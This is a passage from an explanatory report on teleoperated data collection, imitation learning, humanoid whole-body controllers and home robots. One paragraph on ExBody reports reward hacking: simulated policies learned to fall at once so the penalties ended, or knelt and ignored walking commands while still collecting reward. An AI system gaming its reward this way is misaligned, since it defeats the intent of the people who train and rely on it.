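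The term with β smooths the movement. If the headset briefly loses track of the finger, the robot's target might jump from 16 centimetres to 12. Taking q as the distance itself and β as 1 for simplicity, the computer minimises (12 − q)² + (q − 16)², which gives 14, so the finger moves only halfway. If the new reading was right, the finger reaches 13 at the next step and soon approaches 12, but if it was a mistake, the finger has less far to return. A larger β reduces the effect of such errors but makes the hand slower to follow.

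Cheng and colleagues matched seven arrows for each hand. Five run from the wrist to the fingertips, and two run from the tip of the thumb to the tips of the index and middle fingers. The thumb arrows help with pinching. When the operator's thumb and index finger touch, the arrow between them has zero length, which stays zero when multiplied by α, so the robot's fingertips should also meet.

### From recordings to a policy

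The recorded actions are the joint angles that the operator commanded, and behaviour cloning fits the policy to them. Iyer, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *OPEN TEACH*, a paper from Pinto's group, start by looking for the network settings θ that make the recorded actions most probable. If the actions scatter around the policy's output in a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, this is equivalent to minimising

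L(θ) = Σₜ ‖aₜ − π(oₜ; θ)‖²,

where oₜ is the observation at time t and aₜ is the operator's action. The squared error has an awkward side effect. If half the demonstrations pass to the left of a bottle and half to the right, the output with the smallest average error goes straight into the bottle. Operators therefore need to do a task in a consistent way, or the policy needs a more elaborate method that can represent several choices.

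Small errors can also compound. If the hand drifts by 0.1 millimetres at every step, the drift alone will put it 5 millimetres off after 50 steps. But the policy is usually less accurate in positions that the recordings don't cover. If each step also enlarges the existing error by 5 per cent, the hand will be about 21 millimetres off, enough to miss the handle of a cup.

Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem with action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once. They adapted the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a method that other researchers had published in 2023. In its simplest form, the loss for chunks of k actions is

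L(θ) = Σₜ Σⱼ ‖aₜ₊ⱼ − πⱼ(oₜ; θ)‖², with j running from 0 to k − 1.

If a robot predicted ten actions at a time and carried them all out before predicting again, a job with 200 actions would need 20 predictions instead of 200. If each prediction had a 1 per cent chance of error, the robot would finish without an error 82 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if it predicted each action separately. The real gain is smaller because actions further ahead are harder to predict, and the robot can't react to anything that happens before it has finished all ten.

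Open-TeleVision avoids that delay by predicting a new chunk at every step. Most chunks covered 60 actions, or one second, so the robot had up to 60 predictions for each moment. It used their weighted average, with weights of exp(−mi), where i counts up from 0 for the oldest prediction. With m at 0.01, the newest of 60 predictions counted for about 55 per cent as much as the oldest. For unloading tubes, Cheng and colleagues raised m to 0.05, which cut that proportion to about 5 per cent and made the hands steadier but slower to react.

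### What the humanoids learned

They trained a separate policy for each task on 10 or 20 demonstrations. The 80 demonstrations lasted about 100 minutes in total. The table gives the success rate for each stage of a task when the policy received images from both lenses or from only one.

| Robot and task | Demonstrations | Both lenses | One lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, sort cans by colour | 10 | Pick 92%, place 88% | Pick 46%, place 52% |
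| GR-1, sort cans by colour | 10 | Pick 87%, place 60% | Pick 73%, place 63% |
| H1, fit cans into slots | 20 | Pick 90%, insert 87% | Pick 47%, insert 63% |
| H1, fold a towel twice | 20 | 100% at all four stages | 60% at one stage, 100% at the rest |
| H1, unload tubes | 20 | 100% at all three stages | Extract 70%, pass 95%, place 100% |

These are good results for so little data, but each task had only five complete trials. The success rates for single stages also make the robots look more reliable than they were over a whole job. If picking and placing were independent, the H1 would handle one can correctly 81 per cent of the time, and all ten in a trial only about 12 per cent of the time. The test conditions were also narrow. Cheng and colleagues tested whether the H1 could pick up cans from different positions on a grid 12 centimetres square. The robot succeeded every time in the areas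 that the demonstrations covered well, but only sometimes near the edges.

The GR-1 had trouble placing cans correctly because its gripper hid so much of the can that the camera image no longer showed whether it was red or green. Cheng and colleagues suggested that chunks of one second gave the policy about one second of memory, too little to retain the colour from before the grasp. When they put coloured labels on the cans, correct placement rose from 60 to 100 per cent. This fits their explanation, although the labels did not lengthen the policy's memory.

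### Other controls for the operator

In their other systems, the founders balanced price, precision and the range of robots that could be controlled differently. The costs below cover the operator's equipment but not the robot.

| System | Operator's equipment | Cost | Main advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holo-Dex (2022) | Meta Quest 2 headset | $399 | Finger control without gloves or calibration |
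| Open Teach (2024) | Meta Quest 3 headset | $500 | One system for arms, hands and wheeled robots |
| Bunny-VisionPro (2024) | Apple Vision Pro and vibrating finger caps | Motors $1.20 each, plus headset | Two arms that avoid hitting each other, with touch feedback |
| ACE (2024) | 3D-printed arm frames and two webcams | About $600 | Precise wrist tracking for many kinds of robot |

*Holo-Dex* (Arunachalam and Güzey, 2022), from Pinto's group, controlled a four-fingered Allegro hand. It copied the angles of the operator's finger joints for every finger except the thumb, whose shape was too different, so there it matched the position of the tip. The team collected 120 demonstrations for rotating an object in the palm and 30 for each of the other five tasks. Behaviour cloning failed in all ten trials of every task. A simpler method, which found the most similar recorded image and copied the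 movement that followed, succeeded at least nine times out of ten on four of the six tasks. It succeeded only three times out of ten when the hand had to slide a card or a notepad off a table, which the team attributed to the lack of touch sensing.

Open Teach extended the idea to whole arms and mobile robots. One of its co-authors, Soumith Chintala, worked at Meta, which bought ARI two years later. Operators used Open Teach for 38 tasks, from slicing a cucumber to plugging in a USB connector. After ten minutes of practice each, fifteen new users succeeded 76 per cent as often as an expert and took 2.25 times as long, so even an easy-to-use system needs trained operators to collect data quickly.

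Bunny-VisionPro had to keep two arms and two hands from colliding. Ding and colleagues represented each arm as a string of spheres, which made distances quick to calculate, and added a penalty that grew as the arms approached each other. Operators succeeded more often and took 45 per cent less time with Bunny-VisionPro than with a version of AnyTeleop that used the same headset. Policies trained on the Bunny-VisionPro recordings also did better, by 22 percentage points on average. The vibrating finger caps did not contribute to either result because the team designed them after collecting the data. In a separate test with five new operators, the caps usually maintained or improved success.

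A headset loses track of fingers that it cannot see. *ACE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) solves this by fixing a small camera in front of each of the operator's hands, at the end of a jointed frame that measures the position of the wrist. When an operator used it to make a robot pull out a measuring tape, the average error was 3 millimetres. The same equipment controlled humanoids, fixed arms and a four-legged robot. *ViHaTeleop* (2026) criticises the frame's weight and the unstable tracking of its wearable version. *ACE-F* (2025) replaces the frame with a compact folding arm with force feedback, and uses a glove to track the fingers.

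### Taking over when the robot goes wrong

All of these systems record complete demonstrations, including the easy parts that a policy may already do well. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (Yan, Gongye and colleagues, 2026), which Cheng and Wang co-wrote, is about recording only the hard parts. It appeared in April 2026, the month before Meta bought ARI, and lists the university as their only employer.

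People first train a policy on 20 or 25 ordinary demonstrations and let the robot work by itself. When the robot goes wrong, the operator takes over with a tabletop arm that costs about $1,000 to build. The computer saves only the part the operator controlled and adds it to the original demonstrations. It then continues training the policy, which takes less than ten minutes. These recordings include recoveries from the policy's own mistakes, which complete demonstrations rarely contain.

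Two features of the arm make it easier to take over. It follows the robot's movements while the policy is in charge, so the operator's hand is already in the right place. The operator can also change the scale of the movement:

robot position = s × (hand position − centre of the arm's range) + centre of the work area

With s at 2, moving the hand 1 centimetre moves the robot 2 centimetres, which is useful for carrying things. With s at 0.5, the same hand movement moves the robot 5 millimetres. Yan and colleagues tested this by putting a disk with a 15.6-millimetre hole over a 13.6-millimetre pole. At the default scale, even the human operator succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time. The typical sideways error fell from 6.5 millimetres with s at 2 to 2.4 millimetres with s at 0.5.

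The team compared four ways of adding 25 recordings to the first 25. Every success rate comes from 50 trials.

| Added recordings | Sorting cubes: success | Collection time | Disk on pole: success | Collection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | – | 54% | – |
| Complete demonstrations | 40% | 1,233 s | 60% | 474 s |
| Corrections by keyboard | 48% | 335 s | 66% | 261 s |
| Corrections by VR controller | 62% | 267 s | 74% | 333 s |
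| Corrections by tabletop arm | 64% | 253 s | 86% | 227 s |

Corrections with the tabletop arm clearly outperformed complete demonstrations on both tasks and took between a fifth and a half of the time. The evidence for the arm itself is weaker, because it beat the VR controller by only one trial in sorting cubes and six trials with the disk, which could be luck. The corrections also have to resemble what the policy already does. ACT performs badly when it is shown several ways of doing a task, so an operator who demonstrates an entirely new method may make it worse.

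### The price of 10,000 hours

Open-TeleVision's demonstrations lasted less than two hours in total. A general-purpose robot would need far more demonstration time. The following estimate is only an illustration of what 10,000 recorded hours might take.

An operator spends much of the day putting objects back, repeating failed attempts and resting. In Bunny-VisionPro, about half of Ding and colleagues' collection time became usable data, if the demonstration lengths count the ten steps a second used for training. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators recorded 24 hours of data in four eight-hour days, a total of 64 working hours including breaks. The lowest rate comes from *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), in which each robot occupied two people and each person-hour yielded about 14 minutes of data. The table applies these three rates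 to 10,000 hours, assuming that a full-time operator works 1,800 hours a year and the robots run for one shift a day.

| Basis of the estimate | Operator hours | Full-time operators for one year | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person per robot, half the time usable | 19,400 | 11 | 11 |
| One person per robot, breaks included | 26,700 | 15 | 15 |
| Two people per robot | 42,900 | 24 | 12 |

ARI had about 20 employees, so collecting this much data itself could have occupied most or all of them for a year. It could have hired operators instead. At $30 an hour, the middle estimate comes to about $800,000 in wages, which a venture-funded start-up might well afford. But the cost rises in proportion to the data. A million hours would take about 1,500 operators and $80 million in wages, before the cost of the robots. The operators also need to be good, since policies trained on better operators'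 demonstrations succeed more often, as *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) points out.

Researchers can get more demonstrations from each hour of a person's work. Once the robots in *Zetta-RSR* had a working policy, one person supervised four of them and collected 600 more recordings in six or seven hours, compared with 64 hours for the first 600. Computers can also generate variations of a demonstration. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), 150 teleoperated demonstrations took about two hours of a person's time. Generating 2,000 took 2.5 hours overall, but only about a minute of a person's time. *DREAM* (2026) found that a generated demonstration is less useful for training a policy than a real one, but costs about a tenth as much or less.

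These methods do less to address Pinto's complaint that teleoperated data is narrow. An operator can be 3,000 miles away, but the robot still has to be in the kitchen, so 10,000 hours from 15 robots may cover only 15 kitchens. People already work in millions of kitchens, and they are faster than teleoperated robots. In *RoboPaint* (2026), teleoperation took 2.6 to 5.3 times as long as recording people directly doing the same tasks. In *Duet* (2026), it took about four to eight times as long.

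## How does a learned controller move a humanoid's whole body?

The humanoids in the Open-TeleVision experiments moved only their arms, hands and necks. To put a cup away in a kitchen, a humanoid also has to walk to the cupboard, crouch if the shelf is low, and keep its balance. Wang, Cheng and their colleagues in San Diego published four controllers for this kind of movement between February 2024 and May 2025, which is about when ARI began.

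### Why balance is hard

The base of a robot arm bolted to a table stays still however the arm moves, but a humanoid's pelvis isn't fixed to anything, and no motor acts on it directly. Apart from gravity, the only forces on the robot come from the things it touches, usually the floor. The floor can push a foot up but cannot pull it down, and friction limits how hard it can push sideways.

To stand still, a humanoid needs the floor's push to act directly below its centre of mass. The point where the push acts, averaged over both feet, is the centre of pressure, and it can't leave the area that the feet cover and enclose. Every arm movement shifts the centre of mass. Unitree's H1 humanoid weighs about 51.5 kilograms. Suppose its centre of mass starts above its ankles, and it then swings 5 kilograms of arm forward by 30 centimetres to hold a 2-kilogram pan 60 centimetres ahead of the ankles.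 The centre of mass moves forward by

(5 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6) / 53.5 ≈ 0.05 metres.

The robot can press its toes down, which moves the centre of pressure forward by the same 5 centimetres, or it can lean back. Either way it has to be quick. The simplest model of balance treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height H. If the centre of pressure stays where it is, a gap x₀ between it and the centre of mass grows as

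x(t) = x₀ cosh(t√(g/H)),

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. With the mass 0.9 metres above the floor, a gap of 1 centimetre becomes 14 centimetres within a second, by which time the robot has to take a step or fall.

### Calculating the movement or learning it

Optimisation-based whole-body control, the older approach, starts from the robot's equation of motion:

M(q)q̈ + b(q, q̇) = Sᵀτ + Jᵀf

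- q lists the position of the pelvis and the angle of every joint, and q̇ and q̈ are the matching velocities and accelerations.
- M describes how the robot's mass resists acceleration, and b collects gravity and the forces that come from the robot's own motion.
- τ lists the motor torques. S assigns them to the joints and gives none to the pelvis.
- f lists the contact forces, and J converts them into their effect on the pelvis and joints.

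Many times a second, a solver looks for torques and contact forces that satisfy this equation, stay within the limits of friction and the motors, and bring the robot as close as possible to the intended movement. Engineers can inspect every constraint and add a new one without having to train the controller. But the solution depends on an accurate model, and the model becomes wrong when the robot picks up a pan of unknown weight or steps on gravel. In *AMO*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also argue that calculating movements in real time for all 29 joints of Unitree's smaller G1 humanoid takes too much computing power.

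A learned controller does most of its calculation during training. Afterward, the robot only has to run a small neural network, which the G1's onboard computer can do 50 times a second. But engineers give up the explicit constraints, and nobody can tell from the network's weights whether it will keep the robot upright in a situation that training didn't cover.

### The training recipe

The first of the San Diego controllers, ExBody, is a good example of the usual recipe. Cheng, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, ran 4,096 simulated H1s at once. Each received a walking command, such as half a metre a second forwards, and a pose for its arms. The main part of the reward was

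6·exp(−4|v* − v|) + 3·exp(−0.7|q* − q|) + 2·exp(−|p* − p|),

where v is the robot's velocity, q its upper-body joint angles and p the positions of its shoulders, elbows and hands. An asterisk marks the target. A robot that walked at 0.4 metres a second when the command was 0.5 earned about 4.0 from the first term at that moment, and one that stood still earned 0.8. Smaller terms rewarded the right tilt and heading, and penalties discouraged stumbling, jerky movement and pushing joints past their limits.

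A policy trained with a reward like this may earn it through behavior nobody wanted. When every simulated robot started in the same default pose, the policy learned to make the robots fall immediately, because that ended the penalties. Its attempts lasted about a seventieth as long as ExBody's. Starting each robot in a pose from a recording of a person solved the problem. In another test, the team drew the walking commands at random from a wide range instead of taking them from the recordings. The robots knelt at once and ignored the commands, but still collected the reward for their arms.

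All four controllers learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Unlike TD-MPC2, PPO does not learn to predict the results of actions, and the finished controller doesn't plan.

To prepare the policy for a physical robot, researchers vary the simulation, a technique known as domain randomisation. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

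E_ξ[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where ξ stands for the properties of one simulated robot and its surroundings, such as the friction of the floor, the mass of the torso and the delay between a decision and the movement. The average runs over many random values of ξ. Delay matters because balance errors grow so fast. In the model above, the gap hardly changes in the first 30 milliseconds, but half a second later it grows by about 10 per cent in the same time. Wang had worked on this before the humanoids, as a co-author of a 2022 paper on four-legged robots, *Vision-Guided Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Wild with Multi-Modal Delay Randomization*. ExBody's simulations varied the terrain, and AMO's training added delays.

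Randomisation can make a policy walk more cautiously than necessary. If the coefficient of friction is 0.8, the floor can push an H1 sideways with about 400 newtons before the foot slips, but at 0.3 the limit is about 150 newtons. A policy that cannot detect which floor it is on has to stay within the lower limit on both.

### From target angles to torques

These policies do not output torques. They output a target angle q* for each joint, and a simple formula calculates the torque:

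τ = Kp(q* − q) − Kd·q̇

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that resists fast movement. Suppose that a knee has a Kp of 200 newton-metres per radian and a Kd of 5 newton-metre-seconds per radian. If the target is 0.5 radians and the knee is at 0.4, turning towards the target at 0.6 radians a second, the motor applies

τ = 200 × (0.5 − 0.4) − 5 × 0.6 = 17 newton-metres.

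If the robot's weight puts a steady load of 20 newton-metres on the knee, the knee comes to rest 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, short of its target. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can learn to compensate by setting targets beyond the angles it needs, because its reward depends on what the robot does.

Raising Kp would shrink the gap, but a very stiff joint reacts violently to small errors. Cheng and colleagues noted that simulated people in computer graphics often have joints about ten times stiffer than a physical robot could manage, which is one reason controllers built for them don't transfer to robots.

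In *ExBody2* (Ji, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the policy controlling a G1 sets new targets 50 times a second, and these reach the motors after 18 to 30 milliseconds. The robot's low-level interface runs 500 times a second, so the torque can change about ten times between new targets.

### Training with information the robot will lack

A simulator has an exact value for the friction of the floor, the speed of the pelvis and the position of every object. A physical robot has to do without most of these. Pinto worked on a way to use them in training anyway, while he was at Carnegie Mellon and OpenAI. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, started from a method that trains two networks. The actor is the policy π. The critic Q estimates future reward, like TD-MPC2's value model, and training uses its estimates to improve the actor.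 Only the actor has to run on the robot, so they gave the critic the simulator's exact state s and the actor only a camera image o. Training adjusts the critic to reduce

[Q(s, a) − (r + γQ(s′, π(o′)))]²

and adjusts the actor to raise Q(s, π(o)). A critic with exact positions learns quickly which actions lead to a reward, so it gives the actor better guidance.

A physical arm with seven joints then picked up a block, pushed it forward and moved it to a target. It succeeded in all five attempts at each task without any training on the real robot. It failed all 15 attempts when both networks received images. It also failed all 15 when the team removed the random variation in textures, lighting and camera position from the simulation. The team did not vary friction or mass.

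*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out that each image in these tests showed almost the whole workspace with nothing in the way, so the actor was missing little information. The 2017 results therefore show that exact positions speed up learning from images, but they are weak evidence about properties that no image reveals, such as how slippery a floor is.

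ExBody2 and AMO use privileged information in another way. They first use PPO to train a teacher policy that receives this information. A student policy, which receives only what the robot's own sensors can measure, then learns to copy the teacher by minimising ‖a − â‖², where a is the student's action and â is the teacher's. In ExBody2, the student controls the simulated robot during this second stage, and the teacher supplies the right action for each situation. The teacher's actions therefore correct the student's own mistakes, much as operators corrected the robot's mistakes in *Human-Robot Copilot*.

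In 2017, Pinto and colleagues tried a similar method as a comparison. Their student worked from images and copied an expert that had the full state. On the physical arm, it picked up the block in only three of five attempts and failed every attempt at the other tasks. They suggested that copying fails when the expert's choices depend on something the student can't observe. The humanoid students partly avoid this problem because they receive a short history of measurements. A student can't infer friction from one reading of the joint angles, but half a second of readings in which a leg moved further than it should have may show that the foot is slipping.

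### ExBody: imitating with the arms only

Cheng and colleagues designed ExBody to make a humanoid move expressively. They took 780 recordings, totaling 3.7 hours, from Carnegie Mellon's collection of human motion, leaving out those that involved heavy objects or rough ground. About two-thirds of the time was walking, and the rest included dancing, boxing and basketball signals.

After retargeting, many leg movements were still wrong for the H1, which has 19 joints, weak motors by animation standards and a differently proportioned body. The team therefore trained the robot to imitate the movements with only its nine upper-body joints. The legs had to produce the right velocity, tilt and height but could take any steps that achieved this.

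In simulation, a version that imitated the whole body did worse than plain ExBody. Its attempts were 21 per cent shorter, and it earned 40 per cent less reward for arm positions. It also earned 23 per cent less for following the velocity command, but the shorter attempts would account for nearly all of that. The team also tried adding a network that rewarded natural-looking movement, but on the physical robot this version tended to walk with straight legs and stumble. Its torso tilted by 5.0 degrees on average over 14 motions, compared with 2.9 degrees for plain ExBody. The team did not report tracking errors in degrees or centimetres.

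The H1 danced with a person, shook hands, and walked over gravel, grass and wood chips while waving or imitating a zombie. An operator could steer it with a joystick while its arms followed recorded movements. Falls sometimes broke parts of the robot, and the team called for a protective system.

### ExBody2: better data and a teacher

Ten months later, Ji and colleagues brought the legs back into the imitation, this time on a G1 with 23 controlled joints. Carnegie Mellon's full collection has 1,919 recordings, including somersaults, push-ups and rolling on the ground. They first trained a policy on everything and measured how badly it followed each recording s with its lower body:

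e(s) = 0.1·E_key(s) + 0.9·E_dof(s)

E_key is the average error in the positions of points on the body, and E_dof is the average error in joint angles. The researchers then continued training on only the recordings whose error e(s) was below a threshold. A threshold of 0.15 gave the best results. Lower thresholds left mostly simple movements, and higher ones kept too many movements that the robot could not perform.

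ExBody2 also measures the target positions of the robot's hands and feet relative to its own body and follows the recording's velocity separately, so a small lag does no harm. OmniH2O, a rival controller, measures those targets relative to the room during training. If the robot falls 20 centimetres behind, every target is then 20 centimetres away, and the robot has to lunge to catch up.

The teacher received the true velocity of the pelvis and the true positions of the body parts. The student instead received ten successive sets of measurements. The paper's main text also mentions friction and motor strength as inputs to the teacher, but the appendix doesn't list them.

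| Controller | Joint error, simulation | Joint error, physical G1 | Body position error, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExBody | 11.6° | 12.5° | 13.4 cm |
| ExBody, imitating the whole body | 8.6° | 8.4° | 11.5 cm |
| OmniH2O, rebuilt by Ji and colleagues | 9.6° | 8.0° | 12.5 cm |
| ExBody2 without the filter | 7.8° | 7.8° | 11.3 cm |
| ExBody2 | 6.2° | 6.2° | 10.0 cm |

The close match between simulation and the physical robot is encouraging. The comparison with ExBody is weaker evidence of improvement, because ExBody was not designed to copy leg movements. On the physical robot, the upper-body error was 7.0 degrees for ExBody and 6.3 degrees for ExBody2.

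Further training on one kind of movement made the robot more precise. On easy motions, it cut the joint error in simulation from 6.0 to 4.4 degrees. The G1 performed a 43-second dance and a cha-cha. Each specialist policy was good at its own kind of movement, but the team had no smooth way to switch between them.

### Mobile-TeleVision: warning the legs about the arms

An average position error of 10 centimetres is tolerable in a dance, but a hand that far off would miss a cup it was reaching for. In *Mobile-TeleVision*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) judged reinforcement learning unsuitable for the arms. They kept Open-TeleVision's inverse kinematics for the arms and used PPO to train only the legs. Cheng had earlier worked on *Deep Whole-Body Control* (2022), which used a single policy for both the legs and the arm of a four-legged robot.

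If the legs' policy knows nothing about the arms, a sudden reach can tip the robot over. Lu and colleagues gave it a forecast, which they called a predictive motion prior. They trained three networks on recordings of human arm movements:

- An encoder E turned the past second and the next second of movement into a list of 64 numbers, z.
- A decoder D reconstructed the next second from z and the past second.
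- A prior network R estimated z from the past second alone.

Training reduced the decoder's reconstruction error plus KL(E(z | past, future) ‖ R(z | past)), which measures how far the prior network's estimate of z is from the encoder's. Of the encoder, decoder and prior network, only the prior network runs on the robot. It passes z to the legs' policy as a compact description of what the arms will probably do next.

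The simulated arms began with small movements. For each recording, they moved to

q₀ + α(q_target − q₀),

where q₀ is the resting pose. If the robot stayed up for at least 90 per cent of an attempt, α rose by 0.05, and otherwise it fell by 0.01. With α at 0.2, a recording that raised the arm by 90 degrees raised it by only 18. Getting from no movement to full movement took at least 20 good attempts.

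In simulation, the joint error in the upper body was about a quarter lower than ExBody's on both an H1 and a Fourier GR-1. The velocity error in walking was 65 per cent higher than ExBody's on the H1 but 58 per cent lower on the GR-1. Without the forecast, the H1 was about a fifth less stable on the team's measure of tilt.

They then pushed a physical H1. When the robot was standing, it settled in 4.5 seconds on average with the forecast and 5.4 without it. When it was walking, the forecast made little difference. In four tabletop tasks, the average error at the wrist was at most 4.4 centimetres in any direction. This figure may understate the error, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, and the team calculated the wrist's position from motor readings instead of measuring it externally.

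The H1 opened a fridge and delivered a bottle of water, put a container in a microwave, used a lift and walked while carrying a scooter. People controlled it throughout. One operator wore the headset and either worked pedals for the legs or left the steering to a second operator with a joystick.

### AMO: bending down to the floor

Human recordings contain a lot of walking but few examples of someone bending at the waist while reaching sideways with both arms, so a policy trained on them learns little about such movements. Li and colleagues used optimisation, the older approach to control, to generate the missing training data.

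They combined arm movements from human recordings with random torso angles and heights. For each combination, an optimiser searched for leg and waist movements that minimised

L = L_x + L_u + L_CoM + L_rpy + L_h.

The terms penalise straying from a reference state, motor effort, moving the centre of mass out of balance, and errors in the torso's angle and height. The optimisation takes time but only has to be done once. A small network then learned to predict suitable leg and waist angles directly from an arm pose, torso angle and height. PPO trained a teacher policy for the legs and waist, using those angles as a guide. A student policy learned from the teacher, using the previous 25 sets of measurements.

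A computer calculates the arm, neck and torso positions that best match the operator's head and wrists, so the operator doesn't have to think about the torso. It penalizes torso movement more than arm movement, so the robot bends only when its arms can't reach far enough on their own.

The table gives the range through which each controller could move a G1's torso in simulation.

| Controller | Bending | Leaning sideways | Turning |
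|---|---|---|---|
| AMO | 26° back to 90° forward | 27° each way | About 90° each way |
| AMO without the optimised guide | 27° back to 62° forward | 21–22° each way | 51–52° each way |
| Waist motors only | 26° back to 30° forward | 18–20° each way | About 90° each way |
| ExBody2 | 12° back to 27° forward | 4° each way | 6° one way, almost none the other |

ExBody2 learned to copy people rather than follow torso commands, so its narrow range is unsurprising. A fairer test compares AMO with and without the guide. Without it, the average height error while standing rose from 1.5 to 11.7 centimetres, so the robot hardly followed height commands at all. AMO also followed some commands outside its training range, crouching to 0.4 metres when the lowest height in training was 0.5. However, a version trained with random arm movements turned its torso more accurately.

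The team then taught a physical G1 to work without an operator. They recorded 50 demonstrations of each task and trained an ACT policy, as in Open-TeleVision, but its actions also included commands for the legs. In one task, the robot hooked a paper bag by the handle, carried it to another table and slipped its hand out. It succeeded eight times out of ten at picking up the bag, eight at moving it and nine at putting it down. If those stages were independent, it would complete all three about 58 per cent of the time. It also picked up a bottle seven times out of ten and always got the bottle into the bin. In a longer task, it crouched for two baskets near the floor and put them on a shelf at eye level, but the team described only one recorded run.

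AMO does not use the G1's arms for balance. A person who trips throws their arms out, but the G1's arms keep following the operator or the task policy. The optimised examples also assume that both feet are on the ground, so they don't directly show the controller how to bend while walking.

### Rival controllers

In June 2025, soon after ARI began, Cheng, Wang and others released General Motion Tracking (GMT), which was meant to follow many kinds of recorded movement with one policy. In *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GMT with TWIST2, another controller from 2025, and with their own controller, FAST. This group works in China and does not include ARI's Wang. In the simulated test, a robot failed if its pelvis was more than 25 centimetres above or below the recorded height.

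| Controller | Success on FAST's training recordings | Success on unfamiliar recordings |
|---|---|---|
| GMT | 77.6% | 38.9% |
| TWIST2 | 72.6% | 31.8% |
| FAST | 87.1% | 51.5% |

FAST has an advantage in the first column because it had trained on those recordings. In the second column, which is more informative, every controller failed on about half of the movements or more. These unfamiliar recordings mostly involved demanding leg movements, so everyday walking would be easier.

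FAST's joint errors on the training recordings were higher than GMT's, at 7.6 degrees against 5.7, partly by design. When a recording would take the robot's centre of mass too far from its centre of pressure, FAST's training reduces the reward for copying so the robot can keep its balance. On a set of fast movements, this raised the success rate from 84 to 98 per cent. To learn a new style of movement, FAST freezes the main policy and trains a small correction to its actions, as Pinto's group did in FISH. A physical G1 performed single-leg squats and side kicks without such a correction.

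Other groups have tried larger networks and more recordings. Wang and colleagues describe SONIC, first released in November 2025, as an attempt to get a general controller this way. They doubt that the approach suits a robot with limited onboard computing, because a slow network delays the robot's reactions and makes it less stable. SONIC has since appeared in the journal *Science Robotics*, according to the references in *Beyond Kinematic Tracking* (2026). ARI's Wang also contributed to a competing line of work as a co-author of HOVER, a 2025 controller that learned from human motion recordings.

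### Tasks, falls and heavy loads

All of these controllers carry out movements supplied by a recording, an operator or another policy, and none of them can decide which task to do. In AMO's autonomous tests, the movements came from a separate ACT policy that had learned a single task, and a new task would have needed new demonstrations. A general-purpose robot needs a model above the controller that can interpret instructions and choose what to do.

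A robot arm on a table can usually stop when something goes wrong, but a humanoid that switches off its motors in mid-step will fall, perhaps onto someone. The push tests with Mobile-TeleVision show that a learned controller can recover from some disturbances, but they don't measure how often a humanoid would fall in a month of work in a crowded kitchen.

Heavy loads strain a humanoid's balance and joints. A 10-kilogram box held half a metre ahead of an H1's ankles moves the centre of mass forward by about 8 centimetres. If the box is also half a metre from the shoulders, each shoulder has to supply about 25 newton-metres of torque. With a Kp of 100, the arms would sag by about 14 degrees. Mobile-TeleVision and AMO compute the arms' targets from geometry without accounting for weight, so an operator would have to notice the sag and reach higher. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from Shanghai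 AI Laboratory, makes the general point that a policy can adapt to an unknown load only if it has evidence of how the load has changed the robot's movement. Lu and colleagues filmed the H1 carrying a scooter but did not give the scooter's weight.

No public document shows which controller ARI used. Cheng co-wrote all four of the San Diego papers, and Meta helped fund Mobile-TeleVision and AMO with gifts before it bought ARI. ARI could easily have started from AMO, but so could any of its competitors, because Wang's home page links to the models and code.

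## Can a robot do chores in a home it has never seen?

Most of the robots described so far worked in the room where people had trained them. Someone else's kitchen has different light, worktops and handles, so a policy that learned in one room often fails in another. Pinto worked on this problem from 2018 until ARI's last months, and his groups tried several quite different solutions.

The first was to move the data collection into homes. Baxter, which cost more than $20,000, had made its 50,000 grasps at a laboratory table. For *Robot Learning in Homes* (2018), Gupta, Murali and colleagues put a small arm on a wheeled base for under $3,000 and recorded about 28,000 grasps in six homes. The cheap arm often missed the point it aimed for, so they trained a second network to estimate where the gripper had actually gone. In three new homes, the robot succeeded in 62 per cent of its grasps on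 new objects, compared with 18 per cent when it used a network trained on Baxter's data. The home-trained network also did well on Baxter's own recordings, predicting 75.2 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 76.9 per cent for a network trained on Baxter's data.

### Five minutes of demonstrations in each home

Chores also involve doors, switches and drawers, where random attempts rarely succeed. In *On Bringing Robots Home*, Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues (2023) accepted that a robot would need some demonstrations in each new home and tried to make them quick to record. They called their system Dobb-E.

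Its main tool is the Stick, a $25 reacher-grabber with a 3D-printed mount for an iPhone. A person uses it to open a door or pick up a cup while the phone records colour images, distances, and its own position and rotation. The change in the phone's position from one moment to the next serves as the recorded action. The robot, a one-armed Stretch on wheels, has an identical phone mount on its wrist and the same fingertips as the Stick, so the camera's view is nearly the same whether a person or the robot does the task.

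Volunteers used the Stick to record 5,620 demonstrations in 22 New York homes, about 13 hours in all. Shafiullah and colleagues trained an image encoder on the demonstrations without labels. The encoder learned to give similar codes to altered copies of the same image. It raised success by at least 23 per cent compared with encoders trained on much larger collections of internet images.

In a new home, a person recorded about 24 demonstrations of a task from slightly different starting positions. This took about five minutes and produced an average of 91 seconds of data. Behaviour cloning then adapted the encoder and a small policy network to the task in about 20 minutes, so the robot could try the task within half an hour of the first demonstration.

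The team spent 30 days in ten homes, none of which had supplied the earlier data. Dobb-E attempted 109 tasks ten times each and succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts. It succeeded at least half the time on 102 of the tasks. Results varied considerably between objects. The robot opened one household's air fryer in all ten attempts but never opened another's. It pressed a toaster button once in ten attempts and never pressed a kettle switch.

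Most of the tasks lasted only about five seconds, and the robot started each one already facing the object. Every task also needed its own recordings. A household with 50 tasks would need more than four hours to record them, and replacing an air fryer could mean recording its task again.

### A map and ready-made models

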